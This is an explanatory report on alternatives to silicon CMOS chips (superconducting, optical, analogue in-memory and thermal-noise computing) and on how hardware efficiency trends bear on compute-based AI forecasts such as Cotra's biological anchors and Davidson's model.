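Josephson circuits work at about 4 kelvin. To move one joule of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvin, an ideal refrigerator needs (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules of work. Real refrigerators need a few hundred joules if they are very large and a thousand or more if they are small. At 300 to 1,000 joules of work per joule of heat removed, the junction's 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules becomes 0.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which is more than the transistor uses. Ordinary Josephson logic therefore saves energy mainly in the wires.

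Adiabatic superconducting circuits use less energy. In 2020 a team at Yokohama National University described MANA, a 4-bit microprocessor whose junctions use about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. Even including the energy for cooling, that is 20 to 120 times less than a transistor uses. Amir (2026) writes in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* that a more recent memory bit, which stores its value in a vortex of superconducting current, uses about five times the physical minimum energy, but that refrigeration considerably shrinks its claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. If the minimum means the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, the bit uses 2 × 10⁻²² joules, and cooling raises this to 20 to 70 times the limit at room temperature.

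Cooling can't get around the Landauer limit. The limit falls in proportion to the temperature *T*, but even an ideal refrigerator multiplies the total energy by 300/*T*, which cancels the saving exactly.

For superconducting processors, size is a harder problem than heat. MANA has about 20,000 junctions, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The loops that hold flux are micrometres across, so superconducting memory takes up far too much space for a large AI model. The parameters would have to stay in warmer memory, and the cables to it would carry heat into the cold part. No manufacturer makes superconducting processors in volume, and of all the candidates they are the furthest from what existing factories can produce.

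### Optical computing

Light can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix as it passes through a chip, and the multiplication itself takes almost no energy. Modulators encode the inputs as the strengths of light beams, a mesh of adjustable interferometers splits and recombines the beams in proportions set by the matrix, and detectors read the results.

Converting between electronics and light takes energy. Multiplying a vector by an *N* × *N* matrix requires *N* conversions into light and *N* back, for *N*² multiplications and about as many additions. The conversion energy per operation is therefore the energy of one conversion divided by *N*. If a conversion takes 1 picojoule and *N* is 64, that is about 16 femtojoules, less than a third of what Rubin uses for a 4-bit operation. But this leaves out the energy used by the laser, the electronics that hold the mesh at its settings, and the memory.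 The number of photons in a beam also varies randomly by about its square root, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many photons.

Larger matrices would spread the energy used for conversion over more operations, but the optical components are big. The light has a wavelength of more than a micrometre, and an interferometer is usually tens or hundreds of micrometres long, while the gate pitch of transistors is 48 nanometres. A mesh of interferometers holds only a tiny part of a language model at once, so the chip must keep reading new parameters from ordinary memory.

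Lightmatter, an American company, reported in 2025 that its optical processor did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 1.2 picojoules per operation, nearly three times as much as Nvidia's B200 uses. The processor did run real neural networks, which earlier optical chips had struggled to do accurately. Optical links between chips are much closer to large-scale use than optical processors are. They reduce the energy used to move data, but transistors still do the arithmetic.

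### Analogue in-memory computing

In-memory computing reduces the need to move data. A grid of memory cells stores each parameter as a conductance, *G*. By Ohm's law, a voltage *V* on a row drives a current *GV* through each cell in that row, and the currents from all cells in a column add up on a shared wire. Each column thus multiplies hundreds of pairs of numbers and adds the products without reading any parameter out of memory.

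The best-known test chip is IBM's HERMES, which stores parameters in phase-change cells, made of a material that conducts better as a crystal than as a glass. In Katti and colleagues' comparison, it does 9.76 trillion operations per joule in a fast, imprecise mode and 2.48 trillion in a precise mode that takes about four times as long. They list the H100 at 5.65 trillion, but that figure assumes structured sparsity. Without it, the H100 does about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so HERMES is 3.5 times as efficient in its fast mode and slightly less efficient in its precise mode. This is a good result for a 14-nanometre chip, but Rubin has since reached 8 to 10 trillion at 8 bits and 15 to 20 trillion at 4 bits with ordinary digital circuits.

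Each column's current must pass through an analogue-to-digital converter, whose energy use at least doubles with every extra bit of precision. Katti and colleagues consider this a less serious problem for HERMES than the variation between cells and the small number of parameters that fit on a chip. HERMES holds about 4 million, so a model with 70 billion would need about 17,000 chips. Engineers could reload the cells instead, but then they would lose the main benefit of keeping the parameters in place.

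The method also hardly helps training, because training changes the parameters at every step and they must then be reloaded. Chen and colleagues point out that writing to such memories takes much more energy than reading them, and that training needs finer adjustments than most cells can store.

*Predictive first-principles simulations* argues for a version built from two transistors and a capacitor. A digital multiplication and addition involves thousands of switching events, which this cell would replace with a few transfers of charge. The estimated energy is 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, a range that already includes Rubin's peak 4-bit figure. The estimate covers only the cell, which needs transistors designed for accuracy rather than for clean switching.

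Katti and colleagues don't expect chips of this kind to work beside GPUs in data centres soon, because the software and the large-scale hardware are missing. They think the chips would suit robots and sensors better, which run small models on little power.

### Chips that compute with noise

Digital circuits use energy to suppress thermal noise, and some programs use more to generate random numbers. A thermal-noise chip computes with the noise directly. Suppose a circuit's energy is ½*x*ᵀ*Ax*, where *x* lists its voltages or charges and the matrix *A* describes how they are coupled. Heat then makes *x* fluctuate with covariance *kTA*⁻¹, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. After setting the couplings to *A*, a user can measure *x* repeatedly to obtain random samples, and divide their covariance by *kT* to estimate the inverse of *A*.

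Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, argue that such circuits can do with a handful of components what a digital multiplier needs tens to hundreds of transistors to do. Several of these researchers work at Normal Computing, which designs these chips. An early prototype from the company coupled eight circuits and inverted 8 × 8 matrices. An ordinary processor needs only about a thousand operations for that, so the prototype showed that the method works but did not demonstrate a saving. Accurate results also require many samples, since measuring a variance to within 1% takes about 20,000 independent ones.

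Aifer and colleagues also describe the main limit on the gain. If the new chip can speed up only a fraction *x* of a program's running time, the whole program can run at most 1/(1 − *x*) times as fast, and a similar bound applies to energy. The maximum speedup is 2 times if *x* is 50% and 10 times if it is 90%. In present language models, matrix multiplication dominates and random sampling is a minor step. Aifer and colleagues reply that neural networks have this balance partly because researchers developed them on GPUs, and that new hardware would favour other algorithms, such as image generators that work by repeated sampling. They may be right, but the chips, which are prototypes in 2026, will succeed only if a competitive algorithm for them does too.

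### The thousandfold goal

The US Department of Energy has pledged to raise the energy efficiency of microelectronics 1,000-fold over two decades, starting in 2022. Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024), in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, derive this figure from a doubling every two years. *Predictive first-principles simulations* also cites the roadmap for a target of 100-fold in ten years, but doubling every two years would give only 32-fold in that time. A 100-fold gain requires doubling every 1.5 years, after which doubling every 3 years would be enough to reach 1,000-fold by the end of the second decade.

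Both numbers are goals. The roadmap compares the pledge to President Kennedy's moon landing and says no single technology will achieve it. Sixty-five organisations had signed by 2024, and SLAC (2026), a participating national laboratory, invited new members to pledge that September. The goal covers everything from devices to software, so a program that needs fewer operations counts towards it. For operations per joule alone, a 1,000-fold gain is at the top of Ho and colleagues' range for CMOS.

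### How long replacements took

| New device | First working example | Widespread use in computers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | about 1959 | 12 |
| Integrated circuit | 1958 | about 1970 | 12 |
| CMOS | 1963 | 1980s | about 20 |
| FinFET | 1989 | from 2011 | 22 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | from 2022 | 34 |

The last two only changed the shape of the silicon transistor, yet they took longer than the first two. Engineers had less reason to hurry while flat transistors kept improving, and a modern factory is much harder to change than one from the 1950s.

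The early replacements also found customers before they were good enough for large computers. Transistors went into hearing aids and radios, and the American military and space programmes bought the first integrated circuits at high prices. Among the present candidates, analogue chips for sensors and robots are closest to having such a market.

A new technology can replace an older one without being faster. IBM's first CMOS mainframes, in 1994, had slower processors than the machines they replaced, which used a type of transistor that ran hotter. The CMOS machines succeeded because they were cheaper and used much less power. This precedent is encouraging for reversible CMOS, but the two cases differ in one respect. CMOS also put more circuits on each chip, while the adiabatic logic used in reversible CMOS needs more silicon for the same work.

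### Two replacements that failed

IBM worked on a computer made of Josephson junctions from the late 1960s until 1983. The junctions switched much faster than the transistors of the time, but the team still lacked a fast enough memory chip. Silicon had also improved so much that the finished machine's speed advantage would have been too small to justify the cost and the cooling.

Gallium arsenide did not replace silicon in computers, although it works at room temperature and electrons move through it five to six times as readily. CMOS also relies on positive charge carriers, which move no faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, and the material has no natural oxide that makes a good gate insulator. Designers therefore had to use circuits that drew current all the time. The wafers were also small, brittle and expensive. Seymour Cray's company placed only one of its gallium arsenide supercomputers,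 the Cray-3, with a customer, in 1993, and went bankrupt two years later. Gallium arsenide is still used in the radio circuits of phones, which need speed but few transistors.

Both devices beat silicon on the property their developers cared about most but lost on density, memory or cost. Silicon also kept improving. Its efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, so a tenfold lead disappeared in about five years, less than half the time it took to bring the transistor into use. The same rapid improvement drew attention away from reversible computing. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Frank gave up his early work on it because ordinary chips were improving so fast that nobody needed an alternative.

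Silicon's efficiency now improves more slowly, doubling every 2.6 years, so a rival technology's tenfold lead would last almost nine years. Silicon is still improving, though. In June 2026 IBM presented a process with stacked transistors that is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometre one and could reach the market in about five years, according to Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*.

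### What a successor needs

A successor has to beat the silicon chips available when it arrives, with all its own overheads counted. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years from Rubin's 4-bit level, chips in 2040 will use about 1.4 femtojoules per operation. If wires, capacitance and voltage improve only as much as the industry roadmap projects, chips will level off at about 4 femtojoules. HERMES uses about 100 femtojoules per operation in its imprecise mode, so it would need a 25-fold improvement to reach even the easier target. The adiabatic and superconducting circuits are too small and simple to provide a comparable figure.

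A replacement technology also has to be cheap. Electricity costs about a tenth as much as the chip that uses it, so a device that needs a tenth of the power but costs 20% more per operation is a poor bargain wherever power is available. The technology also needs dense memory, or a way to use existing memory without losing its savings.

Past lead times suggest roughly when a replacement for CMOS would have to appear. On the roadmap's pessimistic values, CMOS runs out of gains between 2033 and 2036. If a replacement takes 12 to 22 years to develop from the first laboratory device, that device had to work by some time between 2011 and 2024. On the central estimate, gains last until 2042 to 2047, so the first device could appear as late as 2035. All five candidates meet even the earlier deadline in some form, but a single working device is weak evidence that a technology can replace CMOS. Engineers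 at Manchester had an experimental transistor computer running by 1953, six years before transistor machines took over. The equivalent now would be a complete processor, with memory, that runs a useful AI model on less energy than the best silicon. It would have to exist by about 2030 for a handover in the mid-2030s, or by about 2040 for one in the mid-2040s. As of 2026, nobody has built one with any of the candidates.

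## What the trends imply for compute-based AI forecasts

A compute-based forecast estimates how much computation an AI system of a given ability requires, then uses hardware trends to work out when somebody will be able to afford it. People have made such forecasts since at least the 1990s, so we can now compare several of their hardware assumptions with what happened.

### A brain for $1,000

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

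Moravec checked this against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of a thirtieth of that speed, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction.

Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000, which he predicted for the 2020s. In 1998, a supercomputer costing around $20 million did a few trillion instructions per second. If that figure is taken as 3 trillion, computing per dollar had to rise about 670,000-fold, or 19 doublings. This would have taken until 2017 at the 12-month doubling time he saw in the late 1990s, or until 2027 at 18 months.

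He was nearly right for AI arithmetic. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1998 is about $2,000 today, which buys 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at the H100's 2025 price, three quarters of his target. That performance comes from silicon transistors in circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, rather than from the quantum interference devices he expected to replace ordinary transistors.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, according to *On AI and Compute*. On his chart, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by 2024, about 1/74 of that estimate. If computing per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2035. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, as predicting around 2000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost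 all cognitive tasks, would arrive in the late 2020s.

A $1,000 price matters for mass use, but a laboratory can spend far more. Ten H100s already do 10¹⁶ operations per second. But matching the brain's speed doesn't give a neural network the brain's abilities, which it has to learn. Moravec expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to do the learning and copy the results to every robot. Later forecasters focused mainly on the compute needed for training.

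### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take, with that year's algorithms, to train transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes the world economy). She combined several guesses, which she called biological anchors, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime and the computation done over all of evolution. She then forecast spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress, and multiplied them to find when a developer could afford the training.

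*Transformative AI and Compute* describes her hardware assumptions. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100, after a total gain of six orders of magnitude. Without the levelling off, 80 years would bring 9.6 orders. She also explained how FLOP per dollar could rise about 144-fold in the first 20 years:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
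| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers recover research costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Buyers use each chip for longer as progress slows | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and optimisation | 2 |

Cotra's guess of a doubling every 2.5 years matches the rate Epoch AI has since found across chip generations from the early 2010s onwards, though the sources of the gain have differed from those she listed. She expected chips to become cheaper as their designs stabilised, but designs are still changing quickly and demand for AI has kept prices high. She also expected a factor of two from shorter number formats, and developers who moved from 16 bits to 4 have gained a factor of four.

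Cotra's six orders of magnitude of improvement in compute per dollar are harder to reach with CMOS. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit is about 370 times the efficiency of the A100, the leading AI chip of 2020. Cheaper manufacturing could also help, but only until electricity makes up most of the cost. At the H100's ratio of chip price to electricity cost, even free chips would lower the total cost only 12-fold. Together, these gains would yield an improvement of about 4,300-fold, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, which Cotra's trend reaches around 2050. Any further gain requires cheaper electricity or a successor to CMOS.

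Cotra trusted her hardware forecast only until about 2040 and called it "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates (quoted in Hadshar, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). In 2022 she corrected its starting point. The A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers used about half of a chip's peak speed rather than the third she had assumed. Together, these corrections amount to a factor of 6 to 13, or six to nine years of progress at her assumed rate, so misjudging the present price can put a forecast off by almost a decade even if the trend is exactly right.

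Hadshar also put other people's forecasts into Cotra's model. They came from a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
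| Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

Spending had the largest effect, followed by hardware. Between 2025 and 2050, Cotra's doubling time gives a 1,000-fold gain in FLOP per dollar, and the superforecasters' gives a 68-fold gain. Part of this gap exists because the tournament's question was about the retail price of general computing, which excludes savings specific to AI.

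The superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model imply a 35% chance that enough compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. When asked directly, the same group put the chance of transformative AI by that year at under 4%. Most of their doubt was therefore about something other than the price of compute.

### Davidson's model and AI-assisted chip design

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a model by Tom Davidson that treats hardware progress as a result of research spending instead of extending a trend in time. His fit to historical data gives

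FLOP per dollar ∝ (total spending on hardware research to date)⁵

FLOP per dollar doubles with each 15% increase in cumulative spending. Cumulative spending had recently grown about 5% a year, which implies a doubling every 2.8 years. If annual spending stopped growing, each doubling would take longer than the last. This agrees with Bloom and colleagues' finding that chip progress requires ever more researchers.

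Davidson expected annual research spending to grow 17% a year once governments and companies recognised what advanced AI was worth. Cumulative spending would respond slowly because it includes decades of earlier spending, and its annual growth would take about eight years to exceed 10%. FLOP per dollar would at first double only about every three years.

AI could speed up hardware progress by doing the research itself. If AI automated half of the tasks, people could concentrate on the other half, which would double the output. Running many more AI workers on the automated tasks could multiply output by up to another factor of four before the human tasks limited further gains. Chip research also needs laboratories and machines, so Davidson guessed that even unlimited AI workers would speed it up only about 100-fold without more equipment. His model includes a delay between designing a chip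 and producing it, since manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories.

Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, and he gives 2053 for Cotra's model. He attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth before AGI arrives.

Faster research would also make CMOS stop improving sooner. If research spending eventually had the full effect in Davidson's formula, with a doubling every 0.8 years, chips would make the 240-fold gain between Rubin and the central CMOS ceiling in about six years instead of 21. AI would then have to help engineers replace CMOS by shortening the time from first device to wide use, which has been 12 years or more. AI can probably help most with circuit design and simulation, and less with building factories or finding out how a new device ages.

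### What the forecasts got wrong

The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses calculations by John Crox to compare Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, about 3.6-fold from physical compute and 3-fold from algorithms.

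The forecasts made assumptions about spending and FLOP per dollar that were close to the actual figures, but left out the growing length of training runs. The largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year, which accounts for about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale. With the newer figures, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader and less clearly defined goal. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that she should have assumed faster progress, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for image classifiers and had much more left to gain with the largest models.

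The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. The objection mattered little for the near term, when rising budgets provided most of the growth in compute. It is stronger for the second half of the century, because Cotra's model has spending grow only as fast as the economy in the long run. Much of the rise in the probability of transformative AI, from 46% by 2050 to 78% by 2100, therefore depends on better hardware and algorithms.

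Yudkowsky rejected the method itself because he saw no reason to think the brain's computation indicates how much an artificial system needs. He expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, much as aeroplanes went from impossible in 1900 to possible by 1920. He also thought AI would arrive before 2050, because researchers would look for a new approach if the existing one was going to take that long.

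*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found no such break by early 2026 and credits Cotra with expecting smooth, measurable progress. That record supports extrapolating compute, but it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors, because nobody can check how much compute the system requires until somebody builds it.

The objection matters less while compute grows quickly. Common estimates of the brain's speed span four orders of magnitude, and training compute grows by that much in about six years at its present rate. If only hardware improved, at 49% a year, the same growth would take 23 years.

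More recent forecasts assume that the rapid growth will last at least a few more years. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold, and expects these trends to continue through 2030. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest training runs have since grown 10,000-fold, to near 10²⁷ FLOP. If they kept growing 5-fold a year, they would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in 2029.

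### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, estimates how far chips could improve if people imposed no limits beyond the physical ones. For present technology, it adopts Ho and colleagues' estimate of an about 200-fold improvement, or roughly two orders of magnitude.

The longer-range estimate starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, so the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

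Ten bits is far too few for an ordinary chip. Counting every gate in its arithmetic circuits leaves room for only three to five orders of magnitude of improvement over the B200, so a computer could gain six only if it were at least partly reversible. Cotra's cap is also six orders of magnitude, but it refers to cost since 2020, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

If hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year, a hundredfold gain takes 14 years and a millionfold gain takes 41. Whether there is room for the larger gain or only the smaller one hardly affects a forecast for 2035, but it could determine the result of one for 2060.

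Hardware is only one of the sources of growth Forethought considers. It estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. Making and powering more chips could add five if people used far more of the solar energy reaching Earth, and another nine if they captured all the Sun's output. The software figure is especially uncertain. It starts from the gap between an estimated 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning and an assumed 10²⁹ FLOP for a future model, then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's.

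Ho and colleagues used their efficiency ceiling to estimate a limit on training compute. In 2021 the world used about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of energy of all kinds. At the ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, a one-year training run using that much energy could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly ten billion times what GPT-4 needed.

Nobody could approach this upper bound. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy would cost $14 trillion, and memory, networks and cooling would need energy too. The bound is still informative for very demanding forecasts. Davidson's central estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP, ten times the bound. On that estimate, CMOS chips could train AGI only with better algorithms. Meeting the bound would require a tenfold improvement, which would take about two years if algorithms improved 3-fold a year.

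### What happens if hardware slows

A simple test shows how much a forecast depends on hardware. Suppose a developer needs a million times more training compute. If compute grows by a factor *G* each year, that takes

years = ln(1,000,000) / ln *G*

At older growth rates, where compute grows 4.5-fold a year and hardware contributes a factor of 1.3, a million-fold increase in compute takes 9 years. Without the hardware gain, compute grows 3.5-fold a year and the same increase takes 11 years. If spending grows only 1.2-fold a year, it takes 31 years with the hardware gain and 76 without it.

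The next table uses the 2026 figures, in which training compute grows 5-fold a year and FLOP per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The rest of the growth, mainly in spending, is therefore 3.36-fold a year. The middle row starts instead from the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Without the hardware gain, that growth is 1.68-fold a year. In the two middle columns, hardware progress stops at the central and pessimistic estimates of the CMOS limit, assuming that FLOP per dollar improves as much as energy efficiency.

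| Yearly growth of spending and other factors | Hardware keeps improving | Stops after 240-fold | Stops after 12-fold | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.36-fold | 9 years | 9 years | 9 years | 11 years |
| 1.68-fold | 15 years | 16 years | 22 years | 27 years |
| 1.2-fold | 24 years | 46 years | 62 years | 76 years |

Losing all hardware progress causes a delay of less than three years in the top row and more than fifty years in the bottom row. Hardware now contributes about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale, but it would contribute two thirds if spending grew 1.2-fold a year.

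In the bottom row, the wait is 46 years whether FLOP per dollar grows 49% or 30% a year, because hardware reaches its 240-fold ceiling within about 21 years at either pace and the remaining growth must come from spending. A long forecast therefore needs an estimate of the ceiling at least as much as an accurate doubling time.

Spending can't follow the top row for nine years. At 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $500 million, and in the top row that would rise to more than $15 trillion. Cotra assumed that one developer would eventually spend at most about 1% of the largest economy's yearly output, or about $300 billion in the United States today. At the present pace, spending on a single run would reach that limit in a little over five years.

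If spending then grew only with the economy, at 3% a year, the whole millionfold increase would take about 18 years with steady hardware progress. It would take about 70 years if hardware stopped at the central CMOS ceiling, and about 185 if hardware stopped improving when spending slowed. Rapid budget growth hides the importance of hardware for a few years, but forecasts that reach beyond the 2030s depend mostly on hardware progress.

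The largest training runs have been growing 5-fold a year, while the supply of new computing power has grown 2.5-fold. A single run therefore takes a rising share of the world's chips, which is another reason the growth of the largest runs must slow. Davidson's model limits that share to around 10%. Once a developer reaches such a limit, the middle row of the table is the better guide.

### Can better algorithms replace better chips?

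If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, hardware improvements seem almost unnecessary. Effective compute would grow a millionfold in 11 years even if spending grew only 1.2-fold a year and chips did not improve. Adding the hardware trend would shorten that time by less than three years.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) disputes that rate for training. It estimates that, apart from the switch to the transformer (the design behind current language models), changes to the learning method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It argues that Epoch AI's faster estimate mostly reflects how the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so that larger runs look like algorithmic progress even if nobody has improved the algorithm.

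If that is right, slower hardware progress would also reduce measured algorithmic progress, because training runs would grow more slowly. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and in Davidson's model a shortage of computers can slow software progress.

Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. Suppose a new chip supports numbers with fewer bits and engineers adapt their training program to use them. The gain appears in the chip's operations per dollar, and a developer may also record it as a better algorithm. Multiplying the hardware and algorithm trends then exaggerates the growth in effective compute.

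The cost of reproducing an old model gives a rough idea of the shares. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this breakdown:

| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
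| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 28% of the saving. The other three factors together give a 100-fold saving, or 1.9-fold a year, which is between the two estimates of algorithmic progress. This breakdown is a plausible guess, not a measurement. Copying an old model is also easier than improving on the best one.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) separates hardware price declines from other causes and finds that algorithms improved the efficiency of running trained models about 3-fold a year. Much of this improvement may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. To that extent, progress in small models depends on training larger ones.

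Better algorithms can probably substitute for better chips for several years, and perhaps for decades if there is as much room for improvement as Forethought thinks. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, 12 orders of magnitude of improvement would last 25 years. If they improved 30% a year, they would contribute about as much as hardware did under Cotra's assumptions, and an end to progress in either would substantially delay the date predicted by a long-range forecast.

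### The power constraint

A developer with enough money may still lack electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading models has doubled every year, while the energy efficiency of chips has improved about 40% a year. Together these increase compute 2.8-fold a year. Longer training runs, shorter number formats and fuller use of each chip must account for most of the remaining factor of 1.8.

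Single sites are growing faster still. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so computing per watt rose about 43% a year, in line with the trend for chips.

In November 2026, the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the computing power of the largest site would then be doubling about every eleven months, more slowly than it has recently.

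The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt. If the power draw of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 30 gigawatts by about the end of 2030, as much as all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects much slower growth overall, with electricity use by AI data centres tripling by 2030, or growing about 25% a year.

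Power supply doesn't yet set a hard limit. Data centres of all kinds use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years, and Epoch AI has described how to spread one 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. But if AI's power use doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in just over three years, and grids rarely expand that fast.

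Expanding power capacity also depends on investment. OpenAI's Stargate project is planned to provide more than 9 gigawatts for $500 billion, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. At that price, tripling the 30 gigawatts of 2025 would cost about $3.3 trillion, or $660 billion a year over five years. Five large technology companies already planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026, according to the IEA, although not all of it goes to AI. Investment would therefore have to stay near its present level to meet the agency's forecast, and keep growing to support a faster expansion.

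If power for AI grew 25% a year and efficiency 40%, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a millionfold increase would take 25 years. Without efficiency gains, it would take 63 years. A millionfold increase over today's largest training runs would be 10³³ FLOP. Even chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency ceiling would need about 110 gigawatts for a year to do that much 16-bit arithmetic. That is nearly four times the power capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025.
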